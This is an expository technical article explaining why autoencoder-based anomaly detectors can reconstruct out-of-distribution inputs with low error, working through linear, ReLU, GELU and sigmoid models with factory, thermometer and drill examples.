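# Out-of-distribution generalisation: wanted in representation learning, unwanted in anomaly detection

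## What do representation learning and anomaly detection each ask of a model?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to handle inputs unlike its training data. Researchers in representation learning want as much of it as possible. They train a model to turn raw inputs into features, which are lists of numbers that other people then use for tasks nobody had in mind during training. Features are more useful when they describe many kinds of input well. Anomaly detection aims to pick out the inputs that do not belong. Many detectors do this by measuring how badly a model handles each input, which works only if the model handles the anomalies badly.

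Suppose a factory stamps steel brackets, each with two screw holes. An engineer photographs a few thousand intact brackets with one camera under one lamp and trains a model on the photographs. These photographs are the normal data, meaning the data a detector trains on and should accept. ("Normal" here does not refer to the bell curve.) A photograph of a cracked bracket is an anomaly, an input that the user wants flagged because it differs in a relevant way from the normal data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and then formalises this as a point with low probability under the true distribution of normal behaviour. The concept of normality has to come from the task, which here is to flag cracks but not fingerprints.

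An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is any input from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data, and the user may not want it flagged. If the factory buys a new camera, every photograph from it is an OOD input, even if the brackets are sound. This is a covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves their correct label unchanged. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes it as a change in the distribution of images, P(x), while the distribution of labels given an image, P(y|x), stays the same. A semantic shift occurs when a kind of thing that was absent from training appears, such as a hinge on the bracket line.

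Whether a crack in a bracket is a covariate shift depends on which label the user cares about. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) classifies industrial inspection as covariate shift, since a cracked bracket is still a bracket. But if the label is "intact" or "defective", the crack changes the label, so the shift is no longer a covariate one.

### The autoencoder as a detector

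The standard example of a detector that relies on a model's failures is the autoencoder, a network that encodes an input into a representation and decodes it back into a copy of the input. A greyscale photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 65,536 brightness values. The first half of the network, the encoder f, turns that list into a shorter one of, say, 100 numbers. Those 100 numbers are the representation: the features into which the model turns the input, for use in later tasks. The second half, the decoder g, turns the 100 numbers back into 65,536 brightness values. To score the copy, one subtracts it from the original pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up:

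s(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

This squared distance is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the weights of both halves until the average error over the training photographs is small. The photographs need no labels, because the target output for each one is the photograph itself.

A representation with fewer dimensions than the input is a bottleneck that limits what the autoencoder can copy. One hundred numbers are too few to record every possible image, but they can record a bracket's position, rotation and lighting, while the decoder's weights hold what all brackets have in common. According to Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, the method is appealing because the network must retain what is relevant to most of the data to keep the overall error low, and it reconstructs inputs that deviate from the majority poorly.

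To get a detector, the engineer picks a threshold τ and flags every photograph with s(x) > τ. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) describes the usual way to choose τ based on the spread of errors on the training set. A typical choice would be a threshold that one in a hundred training photographs scores above. A lower threshold catches more cracks but also stops the line more often when there is no crack.

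All this rests on the reconstruction assumption, that the model copies anomalies worse than normal inputs. Ideally, no combination of the 100 numbers stands for a crack, so the decoder draws smooth steel where the crack should be and the error there is large. But training does not guarantee this, and *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) notes that, in the extreme case, an autoencoder that learned to return every input unchanged could detect nothing, because every error would be zero. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, still adopts the assumption but adds that expressive autoencoders can sometimes copy OOD inputs with low error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that the assumption can fail even for linear models.

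### Three kinds of generalisation

Both representation learning and anomaly detection need a model that generalises to new normal inputs. Tomorrow's intact brackets are not in the training set, and each will lie at a slightly different angle, with its own scratches from the press. A model that had merely memorised the training photographs would copy all of these brackets badly and constantly set off false alarms. Generalising to new normal inputs can be difficult because normal data may vary widely. Ruff and colleagues note that in biomedical data, healthy people often differ from one another as much as they differ from sick people, or more.

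Representation learning aims for generalisation under covariate shift, so features for brackets should still work when the camera changes. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers more commonly use covariate shift to test how well a model generalises, whereas many detection tasks focus on semantic shift. In anomaly detection, whether generalisation under covariate shift is wanted depends on the user, and it can't be determined from the training photographs. Ruff and colleagues note that new lighting or recording devices from another manufacturer can shift the normal data, and an engineer who has just replaced a lamp does not want every bracket rejected. Another engineer may want to know immediately that the lens is dirty. Someone checking paintings for forgery is looking for the sort of surface difference that the first engineer wants ignored.

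Handling anomalies well is useful in a model that supplies features. The factory may later want to sort cracks by type or estimate their length, and it can't do either from a representation that omits the crack. In a detector based on reconstruction error, the same ability is harmful, because an accurately reconstructed crack produces a small error and the bracket passes as intact.

Generalising well to unseen images can mean two things. *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (Bauer, 2026) describes normal images as lying on a manifold, a thin curved surface inside the space of all possible images, and distinguishes two directions of generalisation. A model generalises along the manifold when it copies unseen normal images, and toward the manifold when it corrects images that lie off it. A network that replaces a crack it has never seen with clean steel has generalised toward the manifold.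 This helps the detector, because the input and output now differ exactly where the crack is. Generalisation harms detection when it preserves the anomaly in the output.

### Where the accepted set ends

The conflict can be described using the accepted set, the set of all inputs whose anomaly score lies below the detector's threshold, whether or not they resemble the training data. This set is a region in the space of all 65,536-pixel images, nearly all of which will never come from a camera, and it can include points far from any image of a bracket.

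In particle physics, an anomaly might be the trace of an unknown particle. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) uses B for the region of normal data, S for the region of anomalies, and E for the region where the autoencoder's error falls below the threshold. Training lowers the error on B, so B ends up mostly inside E, but it doesn't constrain the error on S. The detector will therefore accept any anomalies that lie in E but outside B, although the model was never trained on anything like them.

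For anomaly detection, E should cover B and nothing else. Bauer's ideal is a network whose output equals its input if and only if the input is normal. The "if" is compatible with representation learning, but the "only if" conflicts with it, because a representation that lets a decoder recover hinges, cracked brackets and photographs from the new camera preserves more information and is useful to more people. A detector built on reconstruction error would accept all of these inputs as normal.

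*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite failures, copying anomalies too accurately and discarding legitimate variation among normal inputs. For example, if the bottleneck is made so small that the model can't reproduce cracks, the model may also lose the difference between left-hand and right-hand brackets. The paper also predicts that as a network gets closer to the paper's ideal for detecting anomalies by its errors, it moves the features of anomalies toward those of normal inputs. A classifier that later uses those features may then be worse at telling the two apart.

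The training loss alone does not determine where the accepted set ends. For example, one network could return every image unchanged, while another returns intact brackets unchanged and turns everything else into the nearest intact bracket. Both have zero error on photographs of intact brackets, however many are collected, yet the first is useless as a detector and the second is nearly perfect. Which of them training produces, or what mixture of the two, depends on the inductive bias, meaning the features of the architecture and training that determine how a model behaves where the training data do not. These include the width of the bottleneck, the type of layer, the starting weights and when training stops. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026), a review of anomaly searches in physics, adds the form in which the data enter the network, since this determines what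 kinds of anomaly a detector will be sensitive to.

Representation learning and anomaly detection require opposite behaviour on OOD inputs, but both start from a loss that leaves behaviour outside the training data unconstrained. *TimeSAE* (2026) presents an autoencoder for explaining the outputs of other models, and its encoder needs to recover the right underlying concepts from OOD inputs too. The reconstruction loss encourages this only on the training distribution, so *TimeSAE* adds a second loss on artificial new combinations of familiar concepts. For anomaly detection, the CMS Collaboration adds a penalty to shrink the region of low error towards the training data.

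Even with a perfect way to tighten the boundary, no loss can determine which differences from the training photographs should be accepted. If the accepted set fits those photographs tightly, the detector flags images from the new camera as anomalies. To accept these images but still flag cracks, the set must extend beyond the training data in brightness and sharpness, but not in the direction of cracks. Somebody has to supply that information through the choice of architecture, artificial examples or a few labelled ones.

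### Knowing an anomaly and flagging it

This conflict applies to detectors that infer an anomaly from a model's failure. It does not show that a model must detect anomalies badly just because it has learned a lot. A human inspector who can draw a crack in detail can still reject a cracked bracket, because her judgement does not depend on being unable to draw the crack.

Suppose one of an autoencoder's 100 features tracks the length of any crack. The autoencoder will copy cracked brackets well, so its reconstruction error will be useless for detecting them, but the engineer can flag any bracket for which this feature exceeds zero. This rule works because the model represents the anomaly accurately. In practice nobody knows in advance which feature will matter, so people use general rules, such as measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the normal data. *Out-of-Distribution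 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the known data. A small step in a direction where brackets hardly vary can therefore count for more than a large step in a direction where they vary a lot. The accepted set is then a region around the normal features, and it can be small even if the model represents hinges and cracks very well.

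Pang and colleagues put such methods in a separate class, in which one component extracts features and an unconnected one does the scoring. These methods need features that preserve the difference between normal and anomalous inputs, but the features may not do so because they were not trained for that purpose. Other detectors flag inputs to which a model of the data assigns low probability, although *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, cautions that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good detection.

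### Training data and scores

In the semi-supervised setting, the training data are all normal, like the engineer's hand-picked brackets. In the unsupervised setting, the training data also include unlabelled anomalies, as might happen if the engineer photographed a month's output without checking it. Ruff and colleagues write the distribution of this mixture as (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal inputs, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the share of anomalies.

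*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) records two uses of the term "semi-supervised". Pang and colleagues, like Bouman and Heskes, use it when all the training data are normal. Ruff and colleagues find that use confusing and would keep the term for cases in which a few labelled examples, including anomalies, accompany a larger unlabelled set.

The reason a network copies anomalies depends on its training data. With mixed data, the loss rewards the network for copying the anomalies in the training set, as *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* points out, so it is unsurprising when the network learns to. With clean data, there are no anomalies to copy during training, so if a network that has seen only intact brackets copies a crack, the ability must have come from generalisation.

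Researchers mostly compare detectors using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

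Suppose three intact brackets have reconstruction errors of 1, 2 and 5, and two cracked ones have errors of 4 and 9. There are six ways to pair a cracked bracket with an intact one. The error of 9 is higher than all three intact errors, and the error of 4 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the network learns to copy the milder crack almost perfectly, so that its error drops from 4 to 0.5, that bracket's error is now lower than all three intact errors. The AUROC falls to 3/6, which is chance, even though the other cracked bracket still has the highest error of the five.

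The AUROC does not determine which threshold to use. In the first version of the example, a threshold of 3 catches both cracks but flags one intact bracket, while a threshold of 6 flags no intact brackets but misses a crack. The AUROC also depends on which anomalies are in the test. A detector can have an AUROC of 1 on a test whose only anomalies are cracks and still accept every bracket with a missing hole.

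## Why can a linear model reconstruct inputs far from its training data?

An autoencoder is linear if its encoder and decoder only multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the results. Scaling the input by 100 therefore scales the output by 100, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. So a linear autoencoder that reconstructs an input x perfectly must also reconstruct 100x perfectly, even if the training data contained nothing like it. If it reconstructs both x and y perfectly, it must also reconstruct x + y perfectly. Linear autoencoders are too simple for many kinds of data, but we can work out exactly which inputs they reconstruct perfectly.

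### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. It first centres the data by subtracting the average training input from every input. It then finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that one, and so on until it has d directions. If the lamp over the brackets flickers, one of these directions might correspond to every pixel brightening together. The d directions span a subspace, which is a line if d is 1, a plane if d is 2, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. PCA reconstructs an input by projecting it onto this subspace, which means moving it to the nearest point there.

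Let V be the matrix whose columns are the d directions, each of length 1. The features of a centred input x are the d numbers Vᵀx, and the copy is VVᵀx. The copy is perpendicular to what it leaves out, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x‖² = ‖Vᵀx‖² + ‖x − VVᵀx‖²

The left side is the squared distance of the input from the training average. The right side is the squared length of the features plus the reconstruction error. The left side, summed over the training data, doesn't depend on V, so the directions that give the features the most variance also give the smallest total error.

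### What a linear autoencoder learns

The weights that minimise a linear autoencoder's training error give it the same subspace as PCA, even though it is not explicitly trained to find the directions of greatest variance. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, derived the best weights directly from the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation that also yields the principal directions. They also showed that nonlinear hidden units do not improve the result. The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer and a linear decoder. If the decoder receives d numbers, all its outputs lie in some d-dimensional subspace, however elaborate the encoder is. The best copy of an input is the nearest point in that subspace, and a linear encoder can find it.

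*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) described the whole loss surface. The encoder is f(x) = Fx and the decoder is g(y) = Gy, where F and G are weight matrices. If the centred training data vary in every direction and no two principal directions have the same variance, the loss has a single minimum, at which GF = VVᵀ. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, from which the loss still falls in some direction. Many of these saddles correspond to projecting onto the wrong principal directions. With three input values and two features, for example, there are three ways to choose two principal directions, of which one is the minimum and the other two are saddles.

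Only the product GF is unique at the minimum. For any invertible d × d matrix C, the weights F = C⁻¹Vᵀ and G = VC give the same reconstructions because C cancels, so a trained linear autoencoder's features are usually mixtures of the principal components. Baldi and Hornik expected C to look rather random after training, and they thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA.

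Adding linear layers doesn't change what the model can do, since a product of matrices is another matrix, but it does change the loss surface. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum is a global one at any depth and width, but deeper linear networks also have saddle points where the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction. Bias terms, which are constants added at each layer, don't make an important difference either, because the best biases only centre the data, as Bouman and Heskes show.

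### Zero error at any distance

Consider a point a = Vc, where c is any list of d numbers. This is the general form of a point in the subspace. The columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and the model's copy of a is

GFa = VCC⁻¹VᵀVc = Vc = a

The reconstruction error is zero however large c is. Since a is as long as c, one can place a as far from the training average as one likes. If every training input lies within R of the average, then a lies at least ‖c‖ − R from all of them. This is essentially the proof by Bouman and Heskes, who reach the last step by moving outward from the edge of the projected training data.

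Suppose two thermometers sit in the same oven, and we record each reading as a deviation from its usual value. The training data are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). All the variance lies along the diagonal, so PCA with d = 1 replaces both readings with their average.

The model reconstructs (100, 100) with zero error, although this input is about 140 units from the nearest training point, so the detector accepts an oven that is 100 degrees too hot. It reconstructs (1, −1) as (0, 0), a squared error of 2, so the detector flags two thermometers that disagree by two degrees, although this input is only 1.4 units from the nearest training point. Bouman and Heskes would score the second error as 1 because they divide by the number of input values.

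No choice of threshold fixes this. Baldi and Hornik point out that the error on a new input depends only on its distance from the subspace, so the accepted set is a tube of unlimited length around the subspace. Lowering the threshold makes the tube thinner but no shorter. With realistic, slightly noisy data, the training inputs have small positive errors, so the overheated oven can score as more normal than any of them.

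The three training points are a special case in which the linear autoencoder's minimum is not unique, because they all lie on the diagonal. A network could learn to output the first reading twice, turning (x, y) into (x, x). This also gives zero training error, but the squared error at (1, −1) is 4 instead of 2. The error at (100, 100) is still zero, as it must be for every linear model that copies (1, 1).

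### Mixtures of normal inputs

In the oven example, a linear model extrapolates along a line. Linear models also reconstruct mixtures of different kinds of normal input, which may be close to the training data.

Yamaç and colleagues analyse normal data that come from several components, each with its own subspace. They define three sets. The union contains every point that lies in at least one subspace. The join is the span of the subspaces, which contains every sum of points from different subspaces. The meet contains only the points that all the subspaces share. The meet lies inside the union, which lies inside the join.

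A machine might move a drill left and right, or forwards and backwards, but never both at once. We record the drill's position relative to home as (x, y, z), where z is height, which should not change. The normal data lie on the x-axis and the y-axis. The union is these two lines, the join is the whole horizontal plane, and the meet is only the home position.

A linear model that copies both axes must copy the whole plane. To prove the general case, let P be a linear map that copies every point in the union, and let v be any point in the join. Then v = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ, where each sᵢ lies in one of the normal subspaces. By linearity,

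P(v) = P(s₁) + P(s₂) + … + P(sₘ) = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ = v

So the model copies v without error. Yamaç and colleagues prove a related statement about the model's range, the set of outputs it can produce. The range of a linear model is a subspace, so if it contains the union, it must contain the join. To conclude that the error is zero, they also assume that the model returns the point in its range nearest to the input. The proof above instead assumes that the model copies normal inputs exactly.

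For the drill, the best rank-2 model (one with a two-dimensional bottleneck) maps (x, y, z) to (x, y, 0). It reconstructs (1, 1, 0), a forbidden diagonal position, with zero error, and (0, 0, 1), a drill that has risen by one unit, with an error of 1. Yet both faults are equally far from normal operation, since each is one unit from both the x-axis and the y-axis.

Similarly, if a linear autoencoder exactly copies a photograph of a left-hand bracket and one of a right-hand bracket, it will also copy their average, a double exposure that shows both brackets faintly. The join can also be much larger than the union. If a factory makes ten products and photographs of each vary in ten directions, the union consists of ten 10-dimensional subspaces, but their join can have 100 dimensions.

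A nonlinear model could avoid the problem. For the drill, it could set z to zero, along with whichever of x and y is smaller in absolute value, keeping x if they tie. This copies both axes perfectly but turns (1, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), an error of 1. The model is not linear, because it copies (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) but not their sum. Yamaç and colleagues show that the union is the best range for a detector that must copy all normal inputs, as long as the model returns nearest points. Any larger range contains the union, and adding points to a set cannot increase its distance from an anomaly. They note that this result concerns the average gap between the scores of anomalies and normal inputs, which does not determine the AUROC.

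They checked the geometry on toy data with two normal subspaces that together span a plane. The nonlinear model in the comparison uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero.

| Model in the test by Yamaç and colleagues | Average distance to copy, normal test inputs | Average distance to copy, anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, two features | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
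| ReLU, two features | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
| Linear, one feature | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

The linear model with two features reconstructs anomalies about as well as normal inputs. Its AUROC is close to 0.5, as the theory predicts when every score ties at zero. The ReLU model reconstructs normal inputs slightly worse but separates them perfectly from anomalies. This shows that a small nonlinear network can learn the right shape in a simple case, but it doesn't show that networks generally do.

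### What happens if the bottleneck is too small

Shrinking the bottleneck to stop the model from copying anomalies can also make it reconstruct normal inputs badly. For example, if the drill moves further along the x-axis than along the y-axis, a model reduced from rank 2 to rank 1 keeps x and discards y. A normal position such as (0, 1, 0) then has an error of 1, as high as the error for a drill at the wrong height.

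If the drill moves equally far along both axes, every direction in the horizontal plane gives the same training error, so a rank-1 model could learn the diagonal. It would reconstruct (1, 0, 0) as (½, ½, 0), an error of ½, but reconstruct the forbidden position (1, 1, 0) perfectly. This anomaly would then have a lower error than every normal position except home. A rank-1 model can therefore flag normal positions as anomalies, while a rank-2 model misses diagonal faults and a rank-3 model misses all faults.

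In the toy test, the linear model with one feature also had an AUROC below chance, even though its average error was slightly higher for anomalies. Errors varied more for anomalies (standard deviation 0.90) than for normal inputs (0.44), so the higher average did not mean that most anomalies had larger errors than most normal inputs.

When the components share some directions, a small bottleneck tends to keep those and lose what makes each component distinctive. Yamaç and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with M equally common components, all with the same average, whose distinctive directions are perpendicular to one another. If each shared direction has variance σ²_shared and each distinctive direction has variance σ²_own within its component, the best linear model keeps the shared directions first whenever

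σ²_shared > σ²_own / M

We divide by M because each distinctive direction varies in only one of the M components. Suppose brightness has a variance of 1 in each of four products, and each product also has one direction of its own with a variance of 3. Across the pooled data, each distinctive direction has a variance of only ¾, so a model with one feature keeps brightness. An ordinary product that sits two units along its own direction gets a squared error of 4. Adding more products makes the pooled variance of each distinctive direction even smaller, since M grows while the variance within each product stays the same. A bottleneck of five features would preserve all four products, but it would also preserve every mixture of them.

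### The gain for later tasks

For any x in the subspace, the decoder can recover x exactly from the features Fx, even if x belongs to a class that did not exist during training. This makes a linear model miss anomalies in the subspace, but it also makes the features useful, because they keep all the information in x.

Suppose a classifier labels inputs by comparing a weighted sum w·x of the original values with a cut-off. Since x = GFx within the subspace, w·x equals (Gᵀw)·(Fx), so a classifier can compute the same sum from the d features and make the same decisions without the encoder being retrained. In the drill example, the two features of the rank-2 PCA model are x and y, and a diagonal fault is any input for which both are nonzero. The reconstruction error does not reveal this fault, but a one-line rule on the features always detects it.

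For PCA, the Pythagorean equation makes the trade-off exact. The features record only the part of an anomaly that lies in the subspace, and the error comes entirely from the part perpendicular to it. A drill that has risen one unit and one that has risen two have different errors but the same features, so a classifier given only the features cannot tell them apart.

The nonlinear model for the drill makes the opposite trade-off. It detects the fault (1, 1, 0) because it reconstructs the fault as (1, 0, 0), but a classifier that receives only the reconstruction cannot distinguish the fault from a normal position. This is a small example of the loss that Yamaç and colleagues predict.

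A detector can also use both parts of the input, by adding to the reconstruction error a measure of how unusual the features are. Denouden and colleagues (2018), cited by Bouman and Heskes, added the Mahalanobis distance in feature space. That would catch the overheated oven, because its feature is 100 times larger than any in the training data. It would not reliably catch the diagonal drill, because if normal positions extend three units along each axis, (1, 1, 0) is closer to the centre of the data than the normal position (3, 0, 0).

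### How often would this matter?

The proofs show that undetectable anomalies exist, but not how often they occur. Bouman and Heskes construct their examples, which they call adversarial, by choosing points in the subspace. An anomaly that pointed in a random direction would hardly ever lie close to the subspace. With 100 features and 65,536 pixels, on average only about 0.15% of its squared length would fall within the subspace, and the rest would show up as error. Photographs also cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, because pixel brightness is limited.

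Small errors in the learned directions also matter. If the line learned from the thermometers is off by one degree of angle, (100, 100) lies about 2.5 units away from it and has a squared error of about 6, so the detector may well flag the overheated oven after all. An input just as far out still has zero error, but it is now roughly (98.2, 101.7).

Real anomalies do not point in random directions, however. An overheated oven raises both thermometer readings together for the same reason that ordinary temperature changes do, so the anomaly lies along the direction the model has learned. A crack has edges and shadows, as an intact bracket does. How much of a crack lies in the subspace depends on the cracks and the photographs, and has to be measured. An anomaly can also go undetected without lying exactly in the subspace, if it is close enough for its reconstruction error to fall below the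 threshold.

The proofs also don't establish how trained nonlinear networks behave. Yamaç and colleagues extend their geometry to curved data by treating each small patch as flat, but their conclusions about reconstruction error still assume a network that returns the nearest point in its range, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Bourlard and Kamp's result that nonlinear hidden units are useless concerns only the error on the training data. Sigmoid units can come arbitrarily close to PCA's training error by working in the range where they are almost linear. Far from the data, their outputs level off, so the reconstruction stops growing while the input continues to grow, and the error eventually rises. Bouman and Heskes searched for and found some distant or unfamiliar inputs that trained nonlinear networks reconstruct well.

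## Do nonlinear networks make the same mistake?

They can, though often in only some of the directions in which a linear model would. A single ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, is enough to show this. Suppose the normal data are numbers between −1 and 1, and training arrives at

f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − 2

For every x in that range, x + 2 is positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and f(x) = x. The same is true at 1,000. But at −1,000 the ReLU receives −998 and outputs zero, so f returns −2. A detector based on f accepts 1,000 and rejects −1,000, even though the two are equally far from the data.

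The training data don't determine where the copying stops. For any b of at least 1, ReLU(x + b) − b also has zero training error and copies every input above −b. With b = 500, the detector would accept −400. A second unit could stop the copying on the other side too. For example, ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x − 2) − 2 copies every training input but returns 2 for 1,000 and −2 for −1,000, so the detector rejects both.

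This example has no bottleneck, but we can add one in the case of the two thermometers in the same oven. Suppose their normal readings agree and range from −1 to 1. The encoder computes a single number, h = ReLU((x + y)/2 + 2), and the decoder outputs (h − 2, h − 2). The network copies (1000, 1000) exactly but turns (−1000, −1000) into (−2, −2), so the detector misses an overheated oven but flags a freezing one. Bouman and Heskes give the general version, in which the normal data lie on a diagonal and the bias is large enough to keep the ReLU active for all of them. The bottleneck doesn't prevent the miss, because the distant anomaly lies on the same line as the normal data.

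### What happens along a ray

For an input x, each ReLU in a network is either on or off. As long as that pattern stays the same, every layer multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network computes Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that these networks divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, each with its own V and a.

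Now take an input x and move outwards along the ray βx by increasing β. A straight line that has left a convex region can't enter it again, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually reach one that it never leaves. From there on the output is βVx + a, which is a straight line. For an autoencoder, the reconstruction error is then

‖βx − (βVx + a)‖² = ‖β(x − Vx) − a‖²

If Vx differs from x, this error grows roughly with the square of β, and the detector eventually flags the input. If Vx equals x, the error stays at ‖a‖² however far out the input is. In the oven example, the network is linear around both (1000, 1000) and (−1000, −1000), but it copies the input only around the first point, where V averages the two readings. Around the second, V is zero.

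With a bottleneck of d features, V has rank at most d, so the directions it copies exactly span at most d dimensions in each outer region. An inexact copy can also hide an anomaly at moderate distances. If Vx = 0.99x and a = 0, the copy is off by 0.1 for an input 10 units from the origin and by 10 for an input 1,000 units away.

Hein and colleagues prove that, along almost every ray, a ReLU classifier's confidence in one class approaches 100%, provided that no region gives two classes identical weights. If one class's score grows by 3 per unit of distance and the next highest by 2, the gap between them grows without limit. A detector that flags inputs when a classifier's confidence is low would therefore also accept distant inputs. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel brightness is limited.

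Their argument shows that the output eventually becomes linear, but this could happen very far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out how quickly it happens. They analysed idealised two-layer ReLU networks, with infinitely many hidden units and infinitely small training steps, and proved that the slope along a ray comes within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. So the linear behaviour can begin close to the data, where a real anomaly is more likely to be.

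In the same idealised setting, a network learns a linear target correctly everywhere if its training data cover every direction from the origin. Copying is a linear target, so a wide network with no bottleneck would learn to copy every input if it were trained on normal data with this coverage. But normal data rarely cover every direction. In the earlier example, the drill's height never changes. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, their networks extrapolated linear targets much less accurately. So the theorem doesn't settle whether a network trained on the drill's normal positions would copy a change in height.

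### Other activation functions

Many current networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function called GELU, defined as xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A single GELU unit grows linearly for large positive inputs and returns almost zero for large negative ones. One might expect a GELU network to do the same, growing on one side of the data and levelling off on the other.

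Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested this by fitting a network with 64 GELU units to x² between −3 and 3. The network's output grew on both sides of this range, with slopes far from the data of +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. It was about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, where x² is 40,000. The output grew on both sides because 34 of the units had positive input weights and kept growing to the right, while the other 30 had negative weights and kept growing to the left. Across 15 networks with between 4 and 128 units, the output of 14 grew on both sides. In the remaining network, every input weight ended up positive, so the output levelled off on the left.

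These networks were trying to learn a parabola, which no function that ends in straight lines can follow. For an autoencoder, straight lines are a bigger problem, because they are what copying requires. Two GELU units with opposite weights can copy every number exactly:

GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = xΦ(x) + xΦ(−x) = x

This works because Φ(x) and Φ(−x) add up to 1. A GELU autoencoder can therefore copy a line that extends infinitely in both directions, as a linear one does.

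A sigmoid network levels off instead. In the experiment by Rocha and colleagues, its output settled near 20 on one side of the training data and 23 on the other. At the edge of that data x² is only 9, so the output kept rising for some distance beyond it. A detector with sigmoid units may likewise accept inputs a moderate distance beyond the normal data.

Bouman and Heskes sort activation functions by smoothness. They expect functions with a sharp corner, such as the ReLU, to extrapolate worst, and infinitely smooth ones, such as the sigmoid, to extrapolate better. GELU is a counterexample, because it is infinitely smooth but still grows without limit. Behaviour on distant inputs depends on whether the function levels off.

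Large networks may also behave differently from small ones. Rocha and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues, who found on eight datasets that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend towards a constant output as the inputs become less like the training data. One reason is that some layers rescale the signals inside the network. If autoencoders do the same, their errors on very distant inputs will be large, as anomaly detection requires. Rocha and colleagues therefore restrict their claim about unbounded growth to networks with no such layers and no limit on the output.

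### Trained autoencoders on simple data

Bouman and Heskes looked for these failures in trained autoencoders. They began with two-dimensional data, where they could plot the error across the plane. They drew 100 points from one bell-shaped cluster, 100 from each of two clusters, or 100 along a noisy parabola. Most of the networks had a layer of five hidden units on either side of a one-unit bottleneck. They counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as near-perfect reconstruction.

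An autoencoder with ReLUs, trained on one cluster, reconstructed points almost perfectly in an area well beyond the data. Its error there was lower than in much of the area occupied by the normal data. In the direction of (−1, −1), the encoder and decoder no longer matched exactly, but some errors were still low enough for a detector to miss an anomaly.

The areas of near-perfect reconstruction were even larger for the parabola, including in a deeper network with up to 100 units in a layer. Far from the data, a ReLU network extends the parabola as a straight line, so the inputs it reconstructs well there are no longer on the curve. They still score as normal because the reconstruction error doesn't measure distance from the parabola. An input that is on the parabola there could get a higher error.

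With two clusters, the ReLU network also copied some points in the gap between them. Bouman and Heskes suspect that the weights of the units responsible had barely changed during training.

Sigmoid networks did better. With one cluster, the area of low error ended at about the outermost data points. With two clusters, a strip of low error ran between them. Much of this strip had a lower error than many normal points, though no part of it had a lower error than every normal point.

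### Handwritten digits

Bouman and Heskes then used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional autoencoder, which slides small filters across an image, on the digits 4, 5 and 7. The network used ReLUs, except for a final sigmoid that kept every output pixel between 0 and 1. The bottleneck had only two features, so the network could not have learned to return every image unchanged.

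To search for anomalies, they laid a grid over the two-dimensional feature space, decoded each point into an image, and ran that image through the autoencoder to measure its reconstruction error. The point (−4.2, −5.2), which lies outside the features of the normal data, decoded into a shape that shared some visual features with the training digits but didn't resemble any of them. The image's error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. In a second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, a point between the two classes decoded into a mixture of both digits. That image's error was 0.022, while the lowest error on any normal image was 1.61.

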